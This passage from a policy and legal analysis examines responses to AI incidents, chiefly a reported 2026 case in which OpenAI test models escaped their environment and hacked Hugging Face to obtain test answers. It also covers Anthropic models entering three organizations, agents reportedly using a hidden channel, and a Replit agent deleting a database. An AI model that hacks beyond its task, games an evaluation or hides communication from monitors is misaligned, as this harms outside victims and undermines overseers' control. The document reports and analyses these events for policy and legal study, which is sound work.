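Section 4 creates no new crime or penalty. It names three federal statutes, which cover identity fraud, wire fraud and hacking (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA). It also covers people who employ AI agents to get data unlawfully, so it would clearly apply to a thief who told an agent to rob a bank. A trader whose agent robbed the bank unasked would also have used AI, but prosecutors would still have to prove the intent that the CFAA requires.

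Nothing in the order specifically addresses AI systems acting unasked. Its stated policy is to harden computer systems against "external threats" and protect American technology from adversaries. The phrase "insider-risk" in section 3 refers to the precautions agencies must take with models that companies share with them. The section's benchmarks would measure how well a model can hack, and a model could score highly without ever attacking anyone unprompted.

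Some of the order's measures could still protect people from misaligned systems. A hospital that fixes a software flaw is safer from both criminals and misaligned agents. Officials who test a model for 30 days might also notice that it ignores instructions, though nothing requires them to check for this. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, doubted that early access would achieve much even against misuse, and asked what the government planned to do with the models it received.

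Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It requires any AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. This requirement comes much closer to addressing misalignment than the order does, but it covers only the government's own systems. The Research Service saw the earlier order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, toward protecting AI from external threats.

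By July 9, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, a far more forceful step than anything in the order. In both cases, the government was concerned about what AI could do and could act without first identifying a culprit.

### Does the period fit the claim?

The table measures delays from the date when an incident became public.

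| Incident | Main target of blame | First known official response | Delay | Binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Chinese state-sponsored group | Letters from a House committee | 13 days | None on Anthropic |
| Breach of Mexican agencies | Unknown criminals | Denials or silence from several agencies | About a day | None known |
| Sexualized Grok images | Users and xAI | India's notice to X | Days | Takedown order, then temporary blocks in two countries |
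| Replit's deleted database | Replit and its agent | None known | None | None |
| Antisemitic Grok posts | xAI | Turkish court order | 1 day | Some content blocked in Turkey |

The only binding measures in the table followed the two Grok incidents. If having a human culprit were the main influence, the two hacking campaigns should have drawn the most forceful responses. In both Grok incidents, anyone could see the harm on X, governments had a large company to put pressure on, and existing law already restricted what people could publish. The hacking victims were mostly organizations, some of which preferred not to discuss what had happened.

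The five incidents differ too much in harm for a fair comparison. Replit's agent caused one customer some trouble, while the intruder in the Mexican case took records on most of the country's population. If a person had deliberately done what Replit's agent did, and the harm had been more serious, the police would probably have become involved. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged two brothers over the deletion of about 96 government databases after the government contractor they worked for fired them. Those databases mattered far more than Lemkin's, so comparing these two cases can't isolate the effect of intent either.

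The two Grok incidents are a better comparison because they involved the same company and product, about six months apart. The sexualized images of real women and children drew action from more countries than the antisemitic posts did, and led Britain to promise new legislation. This somewhat supports the attributability asymmetry. But the images were also a more serious harm than offensive text, and most of the additional pressure fell on xAI, which was already a target because of the posts.

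The claim fits US federal politics better. Congress held a hearing about the Chinese campaign, while the antisemitic posts drew only letters and Replit's agent drew no visible federal response. Trump's order also directs prosecutors toward people who use AI to commit crimes. However, the White House responded to Mythos before anyone had committed a major crime with it. The LessWrong commenter who expected officials to care about AI that finds impressive software flaws predicted this response better than the attributability asymmetry did.

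Officials may therefore react to whatever they recognize as a security threat, whether or not there is someone to blame. Under either explanation, threat or blame, they would ignore Replit's agent and worry about Chinese hackers. The two malfunctions of July 2025 cannot show which explanation is right, because neither looked enough like an attack.

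## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. For five days, most people who wrote about the break-in assumed an outside attacker was behind it. Then OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and that nobody had told them to do it. The break-in was already over, so the announcement changed the perceived culprit but not the acts. Reactions to apparent misuse and to misalignment can therefore be compared within a single event.

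### What happened and when

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, when the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

- **July 9–13:** The models carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions, of which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places 7,677 on July 11 alone.
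- **July 16:** Hugging Face made the intrusion public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know who was responsible, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.
- **July 17:** OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19–20:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face recognized two that it had already replaced after the break-in.
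- **July 21:** OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.
- **July 27:** Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline.
- **August 26:** OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published a separate report on the models' behavior.

OpenAI was therefore a worried customer of Hugging Face for a few days, although its own models had carried out the intrusion. Its July statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI.

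The damage was modest compared with the Mexican breach. According to Hugging Face's summary of its timeline, quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking tests. The models also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories and used accounts on four other services. OpenAI later found that this effort had not improved the models' test scores.

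### From "attackers" to "rogue" models

Hugging Face's first announcement already described an intrusion that an AI agent system had driven "end to end", but it presented the agents as tools that someone was using for an attack, with references to an "attacker", an "adversary" and a "malicious dataset". The company did not know which model the attacker had used. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safety rules someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model that had none. The announcement did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own model.

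Reporters made the same assumption. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) referred to "intruders" and warned that nation-state hackers and cybercriminals were developing similar tools. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* described how "the attackers" stole credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that the company had probably stopped the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

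This guess was reasonable, since most break-ins have humans behind them, and earlier that month the security company Sysdig had reported the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out entirely by itself. The guess also fits Lin's observation that investigators sometimes presume malice.

The first political argument about the incident was also based on the assumption that a criminal was responsible. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with American models, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". If a criminal was responsible, it made sense to argue about which tools defenders should have, and nobody yet had a reason to ask how AI companies test their models.

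On July 21, OpenAI called the event a "security incident" and described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test and looking for ways to "cheat". Its statement used the word "attackers" only for the people companies must defend themselves against. News stories that day and afterward used more dramatic language. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, wrote about the risk of models "going rogue", and the word "rogue" appears in several later headlines collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026).

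| Speaker | Before July 21 | From July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | "attacker", "adversary" | "attacker actions", "the agent", "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" |
| Delangue | "initiating humans" | "no malicious intent" |
| Axios | "attacker", "intruders" | "models", later "accidental hack" |
| OpenAI | No public statement | "security incident", "cheat", and in August "misaligned" |

Hugging Face's engineers changed their vocabulary least. Their timeline still counted "attacker actions", because in security work an attacker is whoever or whatever carries out the break-in. Statements about motive changed much more. Delangue said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record also reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint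 to law enforcement.

On July 25, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He couldn't have asked this of an unknown attacker. Identifying OpenAI made the crime look less malicious, but it also gave Hugging Face a wealthy company to bargain with.

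Delangue's main policy conclusion did not change with the new culprit. On July 20, he argued that open-source AI was the fastest way to equip defenders, and on July 21 he called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to favor this conclusion whoever was responsible.

By August 26, OpenAI was describing the incident in terms used by AI safety researchers. It wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned" with their assigned tasks and called the incident a "warning shot" about AI agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". A year earlier, xAI and Replit had treated their systems' misbehavior mainly as an engineering fault. Gwern had argued that skeptics can always dismiss a warning shot as a minor bug, but OpenAI publicly rejected that interpretation of this incident.

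### A rogue AI or a careless company?

OpenAI's announcement started an argument over whether to blame the models or the people who ran them. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quoted experts on each side. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought that describing the models as acting on their own took some pressure off OpenAI: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the agent appeared to have carried out the hack "all by itself".

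The August accounts contain evidence for both views. OpenAI had not monitored the models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late May, a team at the company had seen agents exchanging unauthorized messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff investigated related activity in an earlier run of the same test and decided they did not need to stop it.

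The models' written reasoning makes it hard to blame only the staff. In the excerpts that OpenAI released, one agent noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then kept going. Other agents called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. These excerpts conflict with Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a model, but the excerpts suggest that at least some agents could recognize the problem. The case may therefore count as misalignment even under Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires a system to cause harm knowingly.

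Several commentators thought the incident reflected problems with both OpenAI and its model. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that AI companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the event a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" in addition to the misalignment. Scott Alexander emphasized the model's behavior more. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he granted that OpenAI might have botched its test environment but thought that people who declined to call this "a misaligned AI going rogue" were missing the point.

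Some people dismissed the event. Critics on the social network Bluesky told Newton that a program has no intent of its own, or that the story was marketing for a powerful model. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made a milder version of the marketing complaint in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. If he had committed felony hacking, he wrote, his press release would have been "written by lawyers, not my marketing team". Krueger described people hearing a warning as science fiction or a boring bug. They can also dismiss it as a publicity stunt, but only when the culprit is a company with something to sell.

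In Carro and Lagnado's bank-robbery study, participants who read about a negligent developer blamed the developer even more than they blamed the AI. In July, the public did not yet have comparable evidence about OpenAI. Most of it came out five weeks later, and some came out later still, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored security warnings from two employees. The story's opening pointed to both the company and the AI, saying that the employees had raised the alarm months before OpenAI's AI "went rogue".

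### How incident databases classified it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents automatically and uses AI to explain why each event counts. It ended up with at least three entries for this one event:

- OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, from before OpenAI's announcement, gave the cause as "malfunction or misuse".
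- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated July 21, called it a "malfunction during testing".
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated July 28, went back to "malfunction or misuse".

The first label was sensible when nobody knew who was responsible, but the third was not, because by then both companies agreed that no person had ordered the attack. Anyone who used these entries to count misuse and malfunctions would count the same intrusion three times and still not know which category it belonged in.

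Human editors at the AI Incident Database created a single entry on July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement. It lists OpenAI as the system's developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. Listing OpenAI as a harmed party is odd but accurate, since the models had also broken into its own research systems.

### Anthropic finds three intrusions of its own

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It disclosed the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations, in incidents dating back to April. Two of the organizations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

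Without Anthropic's search, these incidents might never have become public. They show that misalignment can fail to draw a response because nobody knows it has happened. The same could happen with misuse, since competent spies try to avoid detection. But a company that finds its own models at fault has to decide whether to report itself, and Anthropic reported its incidents after OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity.

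Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with a testing contractor. The models had been given an exercise in breaking into computers, and they mostly mistook the real computers for part of it.

This explanation fits some of the evidence better than the rest. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized in all four relevant runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A person who did the same could not blame everything on bad instructions.

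OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar events, but OpenAI eventually emphasized its models' misalignment, while Anthropic emphasized how people had set up the tests. News coverage partly preserved this difference. In its opening sentence, PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) used "rogue" for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's.

### If the model had been Chinese

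On August 3, Schneier wrote that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis." He also asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI, which is a separate legal question.

Schneier's hypothetical changes the culprit's nationality but not its intent. If he is right, the strength of the response depends partly on whether officials already regard the culprit as an enemy. They might also disbelieve a Chinese company that called the attack an accident, and so treat a misalignment incident as misuse only because of where the model was made.

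The reaction to the Claude Code espionage campaign gives some reason to doubt that a Chinese culprit would have caused a crisis. Lawmakers blamed China for that campaign, yet Washington responded mostly with letters and a hearing. By July 2026, however, American officials were more worried about Chinese AI. The Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios, and sanctions on Chinese developers, according to Newton's newsletter. A Chinese culprit would have strengthened the case for both measures.

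The event did not fit that argument well. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model to defend itself.

### What the change of culprit can show

The intrusion continued to draw attention after July 21, when it emerged that there was no human attacker. Of the 12 reports and company statements in the AI Incident Database's entry, only Hugging Face's original disclosure is from before that date. The count exaggerates the difference, because the earlier period lasted five days and the later one lasted months. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest in a break-in once they learn that nobody ordered it.

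The case can't show how much of the attention was due to the change from misuse to misalignment, because other things changed on the same day. The unknown culprit was identified as OpenAI, one of the most famous companies in the world. Readers also learned that an unreleased model had escaped from a test, which would have been news even if the model had never broken into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had announced that an employee had ordered the attack, that might have attracted at least as much attention.

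The intrusion also doesn't provide a useful baseline for how governments would have responded to a human attacker. Officials suspected a bomb on TWA Flight 800 for long enough to act on the suspicion, whereas the theory of an outside attacker at Hugging Face lasted from a Thursday to the following Tuesday. Nobody named a suspect in those days, so politicians had no particular criminal or country to condemn. Some of the later response had also begun earlier. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that a bill citing the intrusion existed in a draft dated July 13, three days before the public heard about it.

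Researchers could separate these influences with an experiment. They could give people the same account of the break-in, vary only whether the culprit was a criminal, a careful American company, a careless one or a Chinese one, and ask which new rules they would support.

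## Whether anyone could be prosecuted or sued

Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. The legal reason is that hacking laws punish people who mean to get into a computer without permission, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its models to enter Hugging Face's systems. The attributability asymmetry therefore mostly holds in criminal law. But people can be liable in civil law for harm they didn't intend, and California sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November 2026.

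### The federal hacking offenses

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* contains seven groups of offenses. Each requires some form of knowledge or intent, which lawyers call mens rea. Five offenses matter most for AI agents:

| Offense | Required mental state | Human hacker, or user who orders an AI to hack | Company whose model hacks during a test |
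|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intends the unauthorized access | Covered | Only if someone at the company intended the access |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knows of the unauthorized access and intends to defraud | Covered if fraud was the aim | Not unless staff planned a fraud |
| Sending harmful code or commands, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends them and intends damage | Covered if damage was the aim | Not if nobody wanted damage |
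| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intends the access and is reckless about damage | Covered if damage follows | Only if someone at the company intended the access |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intends the access | Covered if damage and loss follow | Only if someone at the company intended the access |

The remaining offenses concern defense secrets, nonpublic federal computers, trafficking in passwords, and extortion. They also require knowledge or intent, so they would not make it easier to charge a company.

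Courts would probably treat an AI agent as a tool, so a user who orders one to hack would be in the same legal position as a human hacker. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) argues that the intent lies with the person who gave the order, whatever software carries it out. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so a thief who told an agent to hack a bank could be guilty even if the agent never got in.

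The trader who only asked the agent to make money is harder to classify. Alston & Bird suggests a court might ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that giving the vague instruction amounted to knowing participation. A trader who had already watched the agent hack something would be in more trouble than one who had only seen it buy shares. Even then, expecting that the agent might hack something is different from intending it to.

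A company can be a defendant under the CFAA because the law's definition of "person" includes corporations. But to prove what a company intended, federal prosecutors normally have to show that an employee committed the crime at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. OpenAI's employees had told the models to hack test targets, not Hugging Face.

Above the Law editor Joe Patrice considered whether the models' purpose could count as intent in *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*. The models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face, and Patrice cited two scholars, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions. If a court attributed the models' purpose to OpenAI, as it would an employee's, the company could be in serious legal trouble. No court has done this. Patrice concluded that OpenAI and its staff had a very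 good defense, because they had tried to contain the models and because AI companies normally remove safeguards when testing how well a model can hack.

### Why recklessness is not enough

The provision on reckless damage looks like the best way to charge a careless company. *AI Gone Rogue*, by Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), argues that a prosecutor could use it against a company that deliberately turned off a model's safeguards but left the model some connection to the internet. Doing so might show that the company disregarded a known risk.

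The provision requires that the defendant intentionally access a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly cause damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. The provision therefore clearly covers a hacker who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and recklessly crashes it, but it may not cover a company that recklessly lets a program break into the network, because the company was only reckless about the access.

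The next offense in the statute, (a)(5)(C), doesn't require any particular state of mind about the damage, but it does require intentional access. Prosecutors would also have to prove damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a dataset might not qualify, but Hugging Face had to rebuild some of the computers the models compromised, which would be better evidence of damage.

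Alston & Bird's attorneys also point to willful blindness, a doctrine under which deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it. That could help prove an offense that requires knowledge, such as fraud, but the offenses that best fit the intrusion require intent. In 1986, Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the offense of obtaining information, partly to protect people who stumbled into someone else's files.

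A case could therefore depend on what OpenAI's staff knew. The warning signs they saw in May and June might not be enough, because an agent can reach the internet without breaking into anything. A prosecutor would want evidence that someone knew the agents were breaking into other organizations' computers and chose not to stop them.

### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student who released a worm, a self-copying program, in November 1988. Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the worm to spread without attracting attention. It entered computers by exploiting flaws in common programs, using connections that let users of one machine access another without a password, and guessing passwords.

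The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by having them falsely answer "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer, which turned out to be far too often. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost each site an estimated $200 to more than $53,000.

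A jury convicted Morris, who received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. He appealed, arguing that he had never intended to stop anyone from using their computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruled that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access.

The ruling could help a prosecutor in a case like OpenAI's. Morris was guilty even though he did not choose each target and the worm spread without further instructions, in a way he had not wanted. Cohen and colleagues cite the case for this reason. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after Porsche sent a software update that caused unintended damage.

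Morris wrote the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, though he didn't expect the damage it caused. Porsche also meant to send its update. OpenAI, however, had tried to keep its models inside a test environment, so the access itself was accidental. The Morris court quoted a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, which seems to describe what OpenAI did.

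On the facts known so far, the argument against applying *Morris* is stronger, but courts have rarely considered the question. The legal scholar Kerr, writing long before AI agents could hack, observed that defendants had disputed the required mental state only under laws that also required damage. Those defendants admitted knowing they had no permission to enter, but said they had not meant to break anything. An AI developer would argue nearly the opposite.

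### The position in Britain

British law leads to a similar result. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person is guilty only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorized. They need not target a specific program or file, so a thief who told an agent to rob whichever bank was easiest would still be guilty. Section 3 covers reckless impairment of a computer, but only if the person knows at the time that the act is unauthorized. As in the United States, recklessness about the consequences matters only if someone has knowingly done something forbidden.

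*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in the Act and raises the question of when it should be an offense to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Such an offense could cover OpenAI's conduct. It could also discourage companies from finding out what their models can do, unless it protected careful testing.

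American prosecutors' record is another reason to draft such an offense narrowly. Patrice recalled the case of Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony counts and up to 35 years in prison for bulk-downloading academic articles he was entitled to read. If lawmakers simply removed the requirement that access be intentional, they would expose many people to prosecution for ordinary mistakes.

### What a victim could claim

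Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA without waiting for a prosecutor. The law allows civil claims if the victim lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of outside forensic specialists probably passed that threshold. Hugging Face would have two years to sue. But it would have to show that a CFAA violation caused its loss, which would still require showing that someone intended the access. The statute also bars claims for negligent software design. Cohen and colleagues think a civil claim based on recklessness or foreseeability might work, but that claim would have the same weakness as a prosecution.

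Courts are willing to apply the CFAA to AI agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser used customers' passwords, with their permission, to shop on Amazon for them. A judge found Amazon likely to succeed on some claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Amazon had already told Perplexity to stop, so Perplexity could hardly say it didn't know that Amazon objected. A developer that received a similar complaint about its agents and did nothing would be in a much worse legal position than OpenAI was in early July.

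Negligence is a better fit because it doesn't require intent. The opening summary of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless and that this caused a foreseeable harm. OpenAI's admission that it had not monitored the models' written reasoning during the tests would help Hugging Face's case. However, courts often restrict negligence claims when the only harm is financial, which could be an obstacle.

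Product liability fits less well because it normally covers products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was running an internal test that included an unreleased model. It would fit the trader's agent better, because the trader was using a finished product. States are already trying this theory on other harms. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Florida filed over ChatGPT in June 2026. The suit combines strict liability with negligence and public nuisance.

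A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026 (AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46) also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in, that something else caused the harm, or that Hugging Face was partly at fault for its own security flaws.

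AB 316 directly addresses the attributability asymmetry. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, the legislature decided that a company could not escape responsibility just by blaming its AI system. The law does not create a new kind of claim or affect criminal cases.

### Why California's reporting law did not seem to apply

SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. SB 53's definition covers four situations:

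- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The intrusion hurt nobody and fell far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, so only the law's provision on deception could apply. That provision excludes behavior during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

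The exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported an allegation that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a hidden channel. If they did so to avoid monitoring, the state could argue that they were deceiving OpenAI. The state would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't say how to measure that increase.

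Reporting the intrusion under SB 53 might not have informed the public anyway. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state has to publish only an annual summary without names. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong, though he expected to do more work as AI changed.

Other parts of SB 53 apply regardless of how much harm a model causes. Large developers must publish safety frameworks that cover risks from using models internally. They must follow those frameworks and must not make misleading statements about whether they have followed them. An intrusion that nobody had to report could still be evidence that a company had broken these rules.

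### Investigations and lawsuits by December 2026

No prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees by early December 2026. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued either. But state officials and advocacy groups acted:

- **August:** Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
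- **September:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed the company.
- **September 29:** The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco.
- **November 12:** Four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that they wanted to halt further development.
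- **November 16:** Bonta sued OpenAI on behalf of California.

LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's own hacking law, and it cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its agents. It wants a court order against further unauthorized access and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". AB 316 may not be enough, because California's hacking law, like most such laws, requires knowing conduct. Preventing OpenAI from blaming its agents would not prove that anyone at the company acted knowingly.

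California Attorney General Bonta instead sued on grounds that don't require proof that OpenAI wanted to hack anyone. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". In Stone's terms, he was arguing that the harm was inadvertent rather than accidental. He was also preparing for the foreseeability defense that AB 316 leaves open.

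OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number makes future incidents easier to foresee, but it is weaker evidence that the July incident was foreseeable, because that depends on how many of the losses came earlier and whether OpenAI had noticed them. An attack on RubyGems, a library of shared code, happened in May but came to light only after the Hugging Face intrusion.

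OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company faces. It has a point, since Anthropic's models had also entered other organizations' systems and California did not sue Anthropic. The advocacy groups did include Anthropic. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written for the groups, cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

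States were also suing OpenAI over more familiar harms. On October 14, eight attorneys general filed coordinated cases against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explained in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resembled earlier ones against Meta. A state that has already sued a social media company can reuse much of its argument against a chatbot company. There was no comparable case to draw on for an AI that had broken into another company.

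### A gap in the law, or in the willingness to use it?

In criminal law, the difference in treatment comes mainly from the statutes. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that a foreign state that had carried out the same intrusion would probably face an indictment or sanctions. That is a fair description of what would happen, but the foreign state would have intended the break-in, so prosecutors who treated the two cases differently would not necessarily be protecting OpenAI.

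Willingness matters more at the investigative stage. A CFAA charge would depend on what OpenAI's employees knew, and federal prosecutors can compel companies to hand over internal messages. Trump had ordered them in June to prioritize crimes committed with AI. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement, but no federal criminal investigation had become public by early December.

Civil law has fewer gaps, but someone has to decide to use it. Hugging Face had reasons not to sue OpenAI, because OpenAI was a customer and Delangue was asking it for computing power. Victims who never notice an intrusion, like some in Anthropic's cases, can't sue. California stepped in less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, but Bonta complained that the company had answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

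California is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation, which would mean little to OpenAI unless a court counted a great many violations. The injunction could matter much more because, unlike a prison sentence for one employee, it could require OpenAI to change how it tests every future model.

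## Political and public reaction from July to December 2026

California's lawsuit was one of the few official responses to the Hugging Face intrusion that could force OpenAI to act. In Washington, the intrusion and similar incidents that came to light later led to letters, an investigation, a hearing and several bills, but none of the bills had become law by early December. The table distinguishes between official attention, proposals, voluntary steps by companies, and binding action.

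| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal |
| July 31 and August | Members of both parties in the House write to OpenAI | Attention |
| August and September | Alabama and California subpoena OpenAI | Binding, but only for information |
| September 9 | A Senate subcommittee chairman investigates OpenAI | Attention |
| September 14 | President Trump calls fears of extinction a "hoax" | Attention, though dismissive |
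| September 20 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Voluntary |
| September 30 | The Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | Attention |
| September 30 | Heads of AI companies visit Trump, and several back voluntary commitments | Voluntary |
| October 4 | Trump announces an AI task force | Attention |
| October 9 | Anthropic says it has cut its internal tests off from the live internet | Voluntary |
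| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Binding if a court agrees |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI said its models were responsible for the intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to address this kind of danger by requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch". Lieu's office presented the bill as a way to stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu warned in a statement that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

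The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) several powers over the largest AI companies:

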